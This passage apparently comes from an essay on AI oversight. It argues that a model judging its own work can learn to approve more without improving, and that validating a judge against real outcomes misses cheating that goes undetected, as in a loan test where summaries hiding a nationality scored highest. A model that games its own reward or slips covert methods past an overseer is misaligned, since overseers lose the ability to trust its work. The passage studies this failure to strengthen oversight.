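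The learner is always available to judge its own work and has information about it that nobody else has. But it overlooks mistakes it does not recognise as mistakes, and when its approval is the reward, training can make it approve more of its work without improving that work.

Zhang recommends checking a judge against real continuations. That is the right check for a forecast of success, but it is not enough for an overseer meant to catch bad methods, because a continuation that cheats without being caught counts as a success. In the loan test, the summaries with a hidden nationality would have passed such a check with the highest scores.
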